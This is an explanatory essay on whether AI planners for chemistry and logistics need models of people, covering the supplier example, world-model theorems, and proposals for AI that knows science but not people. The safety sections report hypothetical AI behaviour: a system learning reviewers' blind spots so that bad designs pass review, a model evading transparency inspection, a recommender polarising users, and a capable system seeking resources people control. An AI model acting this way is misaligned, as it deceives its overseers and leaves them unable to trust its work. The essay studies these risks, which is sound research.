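# Do real chemistry and logistics tasks require an AI planner to model people and institutions?

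## The disagreement, and four ways a plan can represent people

An AI planner is a system that chooses actions based on the results it expects from them. Some planners are search programs. Others are trained policies, which are rules (often neural networks) for choosing the next action from what the system has observed. A growing number are language-model agents, which work over many steps using tools such as email, payments or laboratory software. Companies and laboratories use planners to design ways to make chemicals, run experiments, order stock and send out vans.

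An ordinary job for an AI planner might be to make a 100-kilogram batch of a chemical and deliver it to a customer by the end of the month. The job can be described in terms of reactions, quantities and distances, but it also depends on people and institutions. If a starting material runs short, a supplier's sales desk decides whose order to fill. A regulator may hold up a controlled ingredient. A plant manager decides whether this batch or another one gets the reactor that week, and a technician has to load the reactor and notice when a valve sticks. Then a dispatcher assigns a truck, a driver chooses a route and finds the right loading dock, and somebody at the customer's gate signs for the drums. Someone also approves the planner's spending and can switch the planner off.

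On one view, an AI planner that does this work well will come to represent the people involved, because the outcome depends on how they react, and a planner that predicts their reactions will outperform one that ignores them. The opposite view is that people can enter the plan as a price, a stock list, a legal limit or a delivery window without making the plan any worse.

The answer matters for AI safety because deceiving someone on purpose requires predicting what that person will notice, believe and do. A planner with no model of its overseers can still do harm by accident, and trial and error in training can still leave it with a habit that happens to get past a check, but it cannot work out a new way to fool a particular supervisor. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed AI that knows a great deal of science and little about people. Whether such a system could do much useful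 work depends on which position is right, and the answer may well differ between chemistry and logistics.

### Four representations

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "represent", which can mean anything from putting a number in a spreadsheet to having a theory of someone's motives. Four kinds of representation, ordered from least to most detailed, are enough to classify the cases. In what follows, *a* is what the planner does and *x* is what the person does.

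A *fixed constraint* represents a person as a constant or a rule, *x* = *c*. For example, the supplier sells at 2 per unit, the site may hold ten litres of solvent, or the dock closes at five. The plan does not record that these values depend on people.

An *exogenous process* varies over time, but the planner assumes that its actions don't affect it. The probability of *x* may depend on the season or on past values of *x*, but not on the planner's action *a*. Weather is an example. Planners can also treat suppliers this way. In *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024) trained an ordering policy at Amazon, assuming that a vendor's available supply does not depend on the retailer's orders.

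A *response function* gives the probability of *x* for each action *a* the planner might take. The planner may have learned it from records or assumed it. It doesn't include the reasons people respond as they do. One example is the rule that suppliers deliver late to a buyer with a history of cancelled orders. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2004) measured this pattern across 78 suppliers.

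An *intentional model* derives *x* from what the person believes and wants. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) gave a formal version in which the planner attributes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to another agent, then computes what that agent would do. They call simpler models "subintentional". The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) defines a sub-intentional model as any non-recursive mapping from observation histories to action probabilities, and a response function fits that definition. Intentional models can be recursive because the other agent may also be modelling the planner. To predict the supplier, the buyer has to solve the supplier's problem, which contains a model of the buyer, and so on down to some chosen depth. At the lowest level, the other agents are treated as noise, so even the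 richest of the four representations, in its computable form, depends on an exogenous process.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a small game to show what a planner loses by treating another agent as noise. A player faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 points and the other a tiger that takes away 100. Listening for growls takes away 1 point and points to the wrong door 15 per cent of the time. A second player is then added, and the first treats him as noise that opens each door with probability 0.1 per turn. Two growls in a row from the left are now weaker evidence that the tiger is there, because the second player may have opened a door between them. The noise rate is fixed, so the first player learns nothing about the second however long they play. If the game lasts a single turn, the noise makes no difference.

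The step from response function to intentional model probably matters most for safety. A response function fitted to suppliers is useless for predicting the plant manager. But an intentional model has parts, such as a dislike of risk or a suspicion that the other side is bluffing, that the planner can reuse to predict other people, including its own supervisor.

### The cost of abstraction

To claim that a planner can write people in as constraints "with nothing lost" is to make a claim about a quantity. Call it the *cost of abstraction*: the real-world performance lost when a plan is made with a simpler representation of people instead of a fuller one. If J(π) is the average return that a plan π earns in the world, then

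cost of abstraction = J(plan made with the fuller representation) − J(plan made with the simpler one).

Operations researchers have long used a closely related measure. *A Multi-Stage Stochastic Programming Approach to Epidemic Resource Allocation with Equity Considerations* (2021) describes the "value of the stochastic solution", a measure from the early 1980s of the expected gain from planning with random quantities instead of their averages. *Modelling uncertainty in coupled electricity and gas systems* (2020) presents the same idea as the expected cost of ignoring uncertainty and explains the test, which is to solve the simple problem, fix its first decisions, and see how they perform in the full problem.

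Operations researchers compute their measure by scoring both plans inside the richer model, which they assume is true, so the richer plan can never score worse. The cost of abstraction instead compares how the two plans perform in the world, so it can be negative if the richer model is wrong.

### A supplier in numbers

An invented example illustrates all four representations. A buyer can sell up to 100 units at 10 each. The buyer pays 2 for each unit received, and unsold stock is worthless. The supplier delivers either the whole order or half of it, with equal probability.

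A buyer who treats the supplier as a fixed constraint ("delivers what I order") orders 100 units and expects to earn 1,000 − 200 = 800. Half the time, only 50 units arrive and the buyer earns 500 − 100 = 400. The full order arrives the rest of the time, so the buyer earns 600 on average.

A buyer who treats delivery as an exogenous process does better by ordering 200 units. When everything arrives, 100 units go to waste and the profit is 1,000 − 400 = 600. When half arrives, the buyer has the 100 units needed and earns 800. The average profit is 700, and no other order beats it. The buyer who assumed full delivery averages 100 less, and that difference is the cost of abstraction.

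That cost depends heavily on which constant the simple plan contains. Andaz and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb, which is to scale up the order to allow for the average share delivered. With an average of 75 per cent, the rule gives an order of 133 and the buyer earns about 633, so the cost of abstraction falls to 67. A buyer who assumes that the supplier *always* delivers half of any order will order 200 and earn the full 700. The assumption is false and leads the buyer to forecast a profit of 800, but it produces the best possible order, so the cost of abstraction is zero. This is the strongest kind of example for the view that a plan can represent people as constraints. However, somebody had to know enough about the supplier to choose that constant over the others.

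Now suppose that the supplier reacts by delivering only a quarter of any order above 100 when it is short. It fills orders of up to 100 as before. Real sellers do something similar. *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) cites press reports that PC makers often built only a fraction of the forecast quantity when they suspected their distributors of placing phantom orders. An order of 200 now brings in 200 units or 50, for a profit of 600 or 400, and the average drops to 500. Every order above 100 and up to 400 has the same average. Ordering 100 still earns 600 and is best again.

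The buyer needs a response function to calculate this. The exogenous model fails here, and the failure would be hard to predict. If the buyer has never ordered more than 100, every past delivery fits "all or half, with equal chance" perfectly. The buyer who assumed full delivery orders 100 and earns 600 without understanding how deliveries respond to orders. The more sophisticated buyer, who models delivery as random, earns 100 less, so the cost of abstraction is negative.

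In the final case, the buyer negotiates a standing order of 100 units at 2.50 each, which the supplier always fills. The buyer earns 1,000 − 250 = 750, more than it could earn from any ordinary order.

| What the buyer's plan contains | Decision | Earns if delivery is random | Earns if the supplier reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed constraint: full delivery | Order 100 | 600 | 600 |
| Fixed constraint: 75 per cent delivery | Order 133 | 633 | 500 |
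| Exogenous process | Order 200 | 700 | 500 |
| Response function (short deliveries shrink above 100) | Order 100 | 600 | 600 |
| Intentional model | Standing order of 100 at 2.50 | – | 750 |

The standing order calls for an intentional model because the buyer's records don't show what the supplier would accept. The delivery records contain only orders and arrivals, and no one has ever offered this supplier a contract. The buyer can work out from its own books that a reliable supply beats 600 at any price below 4, but to predict which terms the supplier would accept, it needs some idea of what the supplier wants. Perhaps the supplier sells scarce stock to several customers, has watched them double their orders to get a larger share, and reads an order of 200 as a bluff. Such a supplier might well prefer a firm commitment at a slightly better price.

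A planner can obtain such a model without being good at reading people. Cohen and colleagues assumed that a maker of chip-production equipment was rationally balancing the costs of starting work too early against the costs of starting too late, then estimated the costs that would explain its actual dates. Because the estimates describe the supplier's own costs, they should still hold if the terms of trade change, whereas a curve fitted to past deliveries may not. However, the estimates are reliable only if the supplier was in fact balancing those costs.

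The economist Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, distinguishes three increasingly ambitious problems in public policy: evaluating a measure that a government has already tried, predicting that measure's effect in a new setting, and forecasting the effect of a measure that nobody has tried. For the third, Heckman relies on explicit models of how people choose. Suppose researchers want to know how many more students would attend college if graduates earned more, but graduate earnings have never varied. If students weigh earnings against costs, the researchers can make the prediction from past changes in tuition, because a rise in expected earnings should have the same effect as an equal cut in cost.

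Heckman also makes the case for simpler models, which he calls Marschak's Maxim after the economist who stated the idea in 1953. Many questions can be answered with a few combinations of facts that stay stable when the policy changes, without estimating the full model of choice. The maxim applies to the supplier example. If the buyer has records of several hundred standing orders, offered to similar suppliers at various prices, a fitted curve will show that 2.50 is usually enough. The buyer can then use this response function in place of the intentional model and still earn 750. The intentional model is needed for the first offer of its kind, or for an offer on terms far from any in the records.

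The general principle comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models of the world value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if planning calculations give the same results with either model. A planner limited to those policies can therefore use the simpler model without getting worse results. The paper also proves that the set of equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added, until only the true model is left. For a buyer who never orders more than 100, the reacting supplier and the random one are equivalent. They stop being equivalent if the buyer can place larger orders, and if the buyer can also propose a contract, the planner needs facts about the supplier that neither model contains.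 How much of a person a planner must represent therefore depends on what the planner can do, as well as on the person.

### Rewarded, contained, used

Arguments about AI and people often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether a model of people helps with the task, whether the trained system contains one, and whether the system uses it to plan.

Whether a task rewards such a model depends on the task, and can be defined precisely. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use diagrams of which variables cause which, and call an observation *material* if the best achievable result gets worse when the decision-maker can no longer see it. In the invented example with random delivery, a phone call revealing beforehand whether the supplier would be short would let the buyer earn 800 every time instead of 700 on average. The call is worth 100, so this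 task rewards attention to the supplier. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from an instrumental control incentive, which exists when the agent can affect its own score *through* some variable. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns clicks. It benefits from knowing a user's opinions, and it may also benefit from polarising them so that the user clicks more predictably. Rewarding influence over people is more worrying than rewarding knowledge of them, although the standing order does so harmlessly, since the buyer profits by changing what the supplier does.

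Several recent theorems bear on whether the trained system contains a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent which succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. Their method is to offer the agent either-or goals. In the supplier's case, the agent would have to commit itself in advance either to "at most *k* of the next *n* orders arrive in full" or to "more than *k* do". The value of *k* at which it switches sides gives away its estimate of the probability. If *P* is the true probability of some event, *n* the number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

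√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

That comes to about 0.11 for an even chance, a failure rate of 10 per cent and goals of 50 steps, and about 0.01 if the goals have 5,000 steps. The theorem does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal even though its behaviour contains no information about these probabilities.

Their proof covered agents that never randomise and that see the whole state of the world, which no buyer sees. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed both restrictions and showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) obtained related results for agents that do well only on average.

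These theorems support the view that competence brings knowledge of people, but less strongly than they may seem to. Richens and colleagues recover the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. For a supplier, this is a response function, and the proof does not require the agent to represent what the supplier wants. Nayebi adds that even perfect knowledge of these probabilities does not, in general, settle what *would* have happened in the same case under a different action. The original theorem also assumes that the probabilities are fixed and that every state remains reachable from every other, which is false if a supplier permanently stops dealing with the agent. Most importantly, Nayebi points out that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test. If trainers graded a purchasing policy only on orders of up to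 100, it may contain nothing about what happens at 200.

An agent can also contain a model without using it. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains a model, but they explicitly leave open whether the agent plans with it. A language-model agent, for example, has learned from enormous amounts of human writing and can explain why a supplier might resent an inflated order, whether or not its task rewards that knowledge. It may still place its own order using only a stock list. The safety argument requires that the agent lack this knowledge, or at least that its planning cannot draw on it. Showing that a task does not reward the knowledge establishes neither.

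These distinctions raise four questions about any planner used in a laboratory, a warehouse or a shop. Which people does the result depend on? Does the plan represent them as fixed constraints, exogenous processes, response functions or intentional models? Who supplied that representation? The system may have learned it, an engineer may have chosen the right constant, or staff may be quietly correcting the plan every day. If somebody tried a simpler representation, how much money, time or how many batches were lost as a result?

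## Proposals for AI that knows science but not people

Proposals for AI that knows science but not people differ in how much knowledge of people they allow, but all acknowledge that the restriction would have some drawback.

### STEM AI

The strictest version is STEM AI. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes it as a model that developers train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They also inspect the network's internal computations with transparency tools to check that the model isn't reasoning about anything outside these problems. A system without a detailed model of human behaviour should be much worse at deceiving the people in charge of it.

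Hubinger doesn't think the choice of training problems is enough to make the system safe. He expects that the best possible STEM AI would, in the limit, develop goals that put it at odds with humans. Safety therefore depends heavily on the inspection, but a model that considers only things inside its sandbox could pass and still build a second model that considers things outside it. Hubinger sees two ways to deal with this. Developers could try to stop the model from searching internally for the best way to reach an objective, or they could allow such searches as long as each one aims at a fixed standard for the answer and ignores the answer's later consequences. He suspects that both would be easier if the system didn't model humans, because a system that models agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

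Hubinger rates every proposal on two kinds of competitiveness. One is training competitiveness, which is whether a team ahead of its rivals could use the method without losing its lead. For STEM AI, this depends on how hard science problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. In 2020 Hubinger cited progress in theorem proving and protein folding but left the question open. Since then, the strongest general-purpose systems in science and mathematics have been language models, which learn from human writing, so their training violates STEM AI's first condition.

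Performance competitiveness is a measure of whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger calls this one of the biggest sticking points, since restricting the system to STEM problems could greatly limit its uses. However, he thinks that purely scientific problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology might produce larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. He also notes that STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals that couldn't help with alignment research, because its safety depends on never thinking about humans. It might therefore speed up dangerous technology without making later AI systems safer.

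### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a looser restriction in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. The entry describes an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user and may model minds only through an approved class of simple models. The class might include response functions but exclude any intentional model rich enough to help the AI manipulate its programmers.

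One purpose of the restriction is to prevent manipulation. It would also keep the AI from reasoning about distant superintelligences, make self-improvement somewhat harder, and reduce the risk of "mindcrime", in which a simulation of a person is detailed enough to suffer.

Arbital sketches two designs. In one, the AI can modify itself, and an internal detector identifies when a problem is becoming one about minds and sends it to the approved models. In the other, the AI can't improve itself, its developers know all of its algorithms, and human monitors approve each new subject before the AI models it. According to the entry, the second design would need a great deal of vigilance if the AI tried to start modeling a new human-related subject every second.

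The detector would be harder to apply in logistics than in pure science. Arbital requires it to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model something that humans partly affect. It would presumably allow a model of a protein's shape but flag a model of a lead time, because the supplier's staff help to determine it. It would also flag models of prices, stock levels, traffic and the hours when a reactor is free. In the plan for a 100-kilogram batch, it would flag almost every number that didn't come from a chemistry textbook. The approved models would then have to be good enough for ordinary purchasing and delivery, and only trials in those jobs can show whether they are.

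The entry calls the restriction "very severe" but says that an AI with an excellent grasp of material objects and technology could still achieve some decisive things. A commenter on the page doubts that developers would accept such a large loss of usefulness for safety. He also thinks that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something deeper is wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. His first objection depends on the loss being large, which may be true for sales but not for protein folding.

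### The case for avoiding human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, both then affiliated with MIRI, argued more fully that a system without models of people might be safer. Their main argument is that people could check its work more reliably. Suppose an AI designs mass transit systems, and engineers review its designs for made-up cities before they trust it with a real one. A design that looks good to the engineers probably is good if the AI has no model of them. But an AI that does model them may have found a design that suits their tastes and blind spots, and designs that look good may be easier to find than designs that are good.

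An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good designs and 10 per cent of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. Now suppose the AI has learned what the reviewers overlook, so they approve 60 per cent of its bad designs even though they are as careful as before. The probability that an approved design is good falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent.

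Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. When engineers reject bad designs and adjust the system until its work passes review, they also unintentionally select for systems that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when engineers revise the system, whereas an AI with a model of its reviewers can use that model in every search for a design.

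They also worry about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's objective, the result is probably less terrible when the objective concerns puzzles than when it concerns human preferences. A faulty system with a good psychological model of its overseers could hide its activity from them or find loopholes they missed. Outsiders can also manipulate a system that cares about people's values by threatening those values.

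The proposals describe serious difficulties. Solving a well-defined problem, such as how to manufacture things atom by atom, doesn't tell anyone how to use the solution well. Someone has to turn vague human wishes into exact tasks, and it is hard to see how a machine could do this without modelling humans. Human-like thinking may also be the best way to do some jobs. Finally, tasks reflect the people who set them. Transit systems exist for passengers, and even abstract puzzles and records of chemical experiments contain information about the people behind them.

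Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether to model humans very well or not at all. The choice seems less stark when we distinguish between kinds of human model. A table of late deliveries describes human behaviour but contains very little information about what a safety reviewer will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument depends on how much information a system's output shares with human judgement, which is a matter of degree. An experiment could measure how much a purchasing system's knowledge of suppliers improves its predictions of its reviewers. If the improvement is close to zero, a crude model of suppliers adds little safety risk.

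### Oversight as a source of knowledge about people

Garrabrant discussed the idea in 2021 with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. By then Garrabrant's main reason for it had changed. He thought overseers might learn to tell whether a system was reasoning about physics or about people, but he had little hope that they could tell whether a system was modeling people honestly or in order to manipulate them. Under a ban on all human models, overseers would only have to make the first distinction.

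Shah replied that oversight teaches a system about humans. When people grade only results, such as whether a predicted protein structure matches the measured one, their feedback can reveal very little about them. When they also grade how the system reasoned, it learns what they approve of. A strict ban on human modelling would therefore rule out a form of oversight that might greatly improve safety. Using made-up figures, Shah suggested that grading the reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but add only about 1 per cent in a sales or marketing system, where the task already requires so much of it. In his view, the amount of human modelling depends mainly on the task.

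He also expected systems without human models to struggle with many useful tasks, but he still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He accepted AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as proof that some superhuman science needs no model of people. *General* scientific reasoning seemed much harder to obtain this way, because developers would have to rediscover it through something like evolution instead of letting the system learn it from humans. Garrabrant granted that reasoning found this way might be alien and hard to inspect.

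Shah thought the safety advantage would hold for systems somewhat smarter than humans but fade as systems became more capable. A far more capable system with its own goals might seek resources, find that people control them, and quickly learn about people. That possibility is hard to test in advance, but the effect of oversight is easier to measure. Developers could train two copies of a chemistry system, grading one only on its results and the other on its reasoning as well, then compare how well each predicts its graders.

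### The parts of science that involve other people

The main objection to all these proposals is that a science project includes a lot of work that isn't science. Suppose a company wants a faster computer chip. An AI confined to abstract problems could perhaps find a better arrangement of circuits. But making the chip would take detailed knowledge of existing factories, and deciding which trade-offs are worthwhile would take an understanding of customers. A fully automated chip maker would also buy land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. An AI that did everything would probably displace one that did only the circuits, unless the restricted AI came with staff who could do the rest cheaply.

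Another form of the objection concerns how developers define success. They can formally define a win at chess or a valid proof. For a cancer treatment, they may only be able to define success as patients recovering, which depends on trial staff, doctors and patients. An AI rewarded for recoveries could benefit from predicting these people. If developers instead reward research that looks good to experts, the AI could benefit from predicting the experts, which is the situation that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

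A defender of STEM AI can answer that developers should have the AI only design a fusion engine that works in a physics simulator, and leave the experiments, purchases and construction to people. Knowing about the construction crew would then bring the AI no reward. This seems right, but the simulator has to be accurate, and for new technology that usually takes more experiments. The simulator's designers must also leave out strikes, planning disputes and any other way people affect construction, although these may cause a real project to fail.

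Dividing the work this way leaves the staff to model people. For the 100-kilogram batch, a chemistry system might propose a recipe, and a buyer might then discover that one ingredient won't arrive for twelve weeks. The buyer can enter the delay as a fixed constraint, and the system can plan again without learning anything about the supplier. The company loses little if each round takes an hour, but it may lose the order if each takes a week and the customer needs the drums by the end of the month. The objection is therefore strongest for work with many quick exchanges between technical and human decisions. Finding out how common such work is requires studying actual projects.

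### What competence guarantees

Richens and colleagues proved that broadly competent agents must have learned to predict their environment. The theorem may seem to rule out these proposals, since the environment contains people.

Whether this follows depends on what counts as the environment. The theorem covers only transitions among a finite list of states. If the states are arrangements of atoms in a simulator, an agent can meet all the theorem's conditions without containing any information about people. If one of the states is "the sales desk has released our order", the agent must have learned roughly how likely each of its actions is to get the order released.

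Richens and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare its chance of repairing the machine with its chance of finding an engineer. The engineer is a state for the robot to reach, like a charging station, and the goal doesn't include the engineer's beliefs or wishes.

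The guarantee is also weak for rare events. Take an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent on goals of 50 steps, and suppose that a certain action makes an auditor reopen a file 1 per cent of the time. The theorem's limit on the error is

√( 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / (49 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.021,

which is twice the probability itself. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. To bring the limit down to 0.001, it would have to be equally competent at goals of about 22,000 steps. Many of the human reactions that matter for safety are probably rare in this sense.

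Earlier results of this kind were weaker or covered different situations. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces them to the 1970 "good regulator theorem", that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, which is true even of a constant policy. By that standard, a buyer who orders 100 units every week regardless of events could count as having a model of the supplier.

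A theorem from 2024 shows that agents that adapt to changes in their environment must learn an approximate model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can pursue new goals in an unchanging environment without such a model. Suppose that a supplier's stock and its quoted delivery date always move together. An agent could meet all its goals without knowing which determines the other, but it would need to know if a new sales manager began quoting dates on a different basis. Adapting to changes in staff and rules can therefore require knowledge of institutions that pursuing a wider range of goals doesn't.

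Another complication is that an agent often isn't told whom it is dealing with. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that see only their own history, so they must rely on memory for anything they know about their present situation. Nayebi proves that good performance across a mixture of regimes requires internal variables that track the current regime. If a laboratory has a strict inspector and a lenient one, and the best action depends on who is on duty, a competent agent must keep track of which inspector is there. That one fact may be enough, though, and the agent need not store why the inspector is strict.

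Cifuentes points to a way an agent could know even less. In the extended theorem, the goals refer to the real state of the world, which the agent may not see. If developers instead state the goals in terms of observations, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, they could replace "the customer has the drums" with "a signed delivery note arrives." The agent would then need to predict only the notes. It might know nothing about what the customer believes, but it would also have no reason to ensure that the drums arrive.

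*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) gives the closest result for STEM AI, which is that an agent that is competent on average over a fixed distribution of tasks must contain a *partial* model of the world. If developers choose only abstract chemistry tasks, competence at those tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent also models people.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary. Researchers could run similar tests on purchasing or laboratory agents, with human responses among the states, to measure how much such agents learn about people.

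### What a planner can leave out

The value equivalence principle of Grimm and colleagues supports leaving people out of the model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes value-equivalent models as ignoring aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. A planner that compares two recipes can therefore ignore human behaviour if it doesn't change their ranking.

Grimm and colleagues also calculated how much freedom this leaves. Imagine a small laboratory with 10 possible states and 4 actions. Each of the 40 combinations of state and action leads to 10 possible next states, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so a complete model has 40 × 9 = 360 free numbers. A value function gives the expected future reward from each state. If the planner uses *m* independent policies and *k* independent value functions, the number left undetermined is at most

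|S| × (|S||A| − *mk*),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 4 policies and 2 value functions, up to 10 × (40 − 8) = 320 of the 360 numbers may remain undetermined without affecting the planning calculations. With 10 value functions, none do. A planner with a few narrow purposes can therefore be wrong about most of its environment.

Leaving things out of a model can even improve a plan. Grimm and colleagues prove that when a model has limited capacity, fitting it to predict everything as accurately as possible can miss a simpler model that would have been perfect for planning. They also compared models fitted for prediction with models fitted for planning on small navigation, catching and pole-balancing tasks. They learned each model from data gathered by random actions, planned with it and tested the plan in the true environment. The models fitted for planning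 largely outperformed the others, especially when capacity was tight. By analogy, a purchasing system that uses its limited capacity to predict everything its suppliers do could make worse orders than one that predicts only what arrives.

The principle doesn't imply that a planner can ignore people. The return from an on-time delivery depends on the supplier, the plant manager and the driver, so an adequate model has to represent their combined effect accurately, even if only as a delay. Someone must also know in advance which policies and value functions matter.

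Developers who want a planner with little knowledge of people can restrict its actions, because what a planner needs to model depends on what it can do. A planner that can choose only the date of an order may need only a distribution of lead times. But if it can't send email, developers lose whatever benefit its messages to the supplier would have brought.

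## Synthesis-planning software: suppliers and patents as lists

Chemists already use synthesis-planning software, which contains a great deal of chemistry and almost no information about people. It proposes recipes for making a chemical but leaves the buying, negotiating and laboratory work to its users. It represents suppliers, regulators and patent holders as lists, so it is a good case for studying what fixed constraints can and can't do.

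### How the search works

These programs automate *retrosynthesis*, which chemists also do by hand. *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (2017) describes it as working backwards from the target molecule. The chemist replaces the target with simpler molecules that could react to form it, then repeats this with each of those until reaching building blocks that are known or on sale. The chemist then carries out the reactions in the laboratory in the opposite order.

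AiZynthFinder, a free program from the drug company AstraZeneca, does this with a tree search. Genheden, Thakkar and colleagues (2020), in *AiZynthFinder*, describe a cycle that the program repeats until it reaches a time limit or a set number of rounds:

1. Choose a node of the tree to work on. Each node holds the molecules that a partly finished recipe would need. The program favours nodes that have scored well and nodes it has rarely tried.
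2. Propose a disconnection, which is a way of splitting a molecule into possible ingredients. A neural network ranks the general reaction rules, called templates, that might apply. It learned them from recorded reactions, and so from whatever chemists chose to try and write down.
3. Look up the ingredients on a stock list. If any are missing, the program splits them further, up to a maximum number of steps.
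4. Score the result and pass the score back up the tree. Recipes score higher if more of their ingredients are in stock and if they need fewer reactions.

A target counts as "solved" when every remaining molecule is on the stock list.

ASKCOS, a free suite of programs from MIT, offers a similar search. Tu, Choure and colleagues (2025), in *ASKCOS*, give the formula it uses to decide which reaction to explore next:

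priority = *sv*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N*/*n*).

Here *s* is the neural network's score for the reaction, *n* is how many times the search has tried it, *N* is how many times the search has visited the molecule the reaction would produce, and *c* sets how strongly the search favours untried options. Supplier information enters through *v*, the average "buyability" of the ingredients, which is 1 for an ingredient on the list and 0 for one that isn't.

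Suppose the search has tried two reactions once each, so the second term is the same for both. Reaction A has a score of 0.5, but only one of its two ingredients is on the list, so its first term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Reaction B has a score of 0.3 and both ingredients are on the list, so its first term is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the search explores B first. Deleting one of B's ingredients from the list lowers its first term to 0.15, so the search explores A first. A supplier can influence the search only through such changes to the list.

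The list doesn't have to come from a supplier for the search to run the same way. Genheden and colleagues point out that a user could replace the list with a rule, such as treating every molecule with fewer than seven carbon atoms as purchasable.

### Prices, bans and patents

Users can make the list stricter. Saigiridharan, Hassen and colleagues (2024) describe optional limits on an ingredient's price and on the minimum amount available in *AiZynthFinder 4.0*. Tu and colleagues set a limit of $100 per gram when they tested ASKCOS on 75 recently approved drugs. ASKCOS users can also ban patented, toxic or otherwise undesirable chemicals and reactions from later recipes. Each ban list belongs to one user's account, so two chemists in the same company may be planning under different rules without realising it.

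Patents are harder to turn into a list, because a company can patent a way of making a chemical as well as the chemical itself. In 2019, Chemistry World reported on a method that Molga and co-authors had developed for Chematica, a program containing about 60,000 reaction rules entered by scientists. The method identifies the steps that existing patents rely on and the bonds those steps form in the target molecule. It marks these bonds "not to be cut", so the program must search for a different route.

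Most patented routes to the antibiotic linezolid depend on forming one particular ring. Without restrictions, Chematica proposed a similar route. When the researchers barred steps that form the ring, it found several different routes within five minutes. It also found plausible alternatives for the diabetes drug sitagliptin and the cancer drug panobinostat. Nobody had yet tested the new routes in a laboratory.

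These searches represent the patent holder only as a few bonds that the program may not cut. This works for a single search, because the patents in force won't change while it runs, but it works less well for a company deciding whether to spend years developing a route, because patent holders can use the software too. Bartosz Grzybowski, one of Chematica's developers, told Chemistry World that such tools could help large companies protect their inventions better. If the original maker runs the search first and patents the alternatives, a competitor's list of frozen bonds will be longer by the time its own route is ready. Predicting that requires at least a response function for the patent holder.

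### Finding new ingredients in a pandemic

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers at the University of Michigan used Chematica, by then called Synthia, to plan around expected shortages. *Reinforcing the supply chain of umifenovir and other antiviral drugs* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes their search for new ways to make 12 drugs that doctors might use against the disease. They listed the starting materials in each drug's published and patented routes, excluded those materials from the search, and generally told the software to minimise the cost of ingredients. They then reviewed the proposals by hand, favouring short routes that would be practical at a scale of several kilograms.

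The researchers made the exclusion list because they expected that if one of the drugs worked, manufacturers everywhere would want the same ingredients and stocks would run out. The software did not model this demand, so the researchers gave it a list of forbidden molecules. They exempted ethyl acetoacetate, an ingredient of existing umifenovir routes, because it is a commodity chemical that costs about three cents a gram, a choice that also took some knowledge of the market.

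The team made umifenovir by four of the proposed routes. All the changes they describe were to the chemistry. For example, one reaction gave mostly unwanted products, so they added a step to steer it toward the intended one, and they replaced an inefficient three-step sequence with a single known reaction. A richer model of suppliers would not have prevented any of these problems. At laboratory scale, the study is good evidence that a planner can treat suppliers as constraints, if somebody chooses the constraints well.

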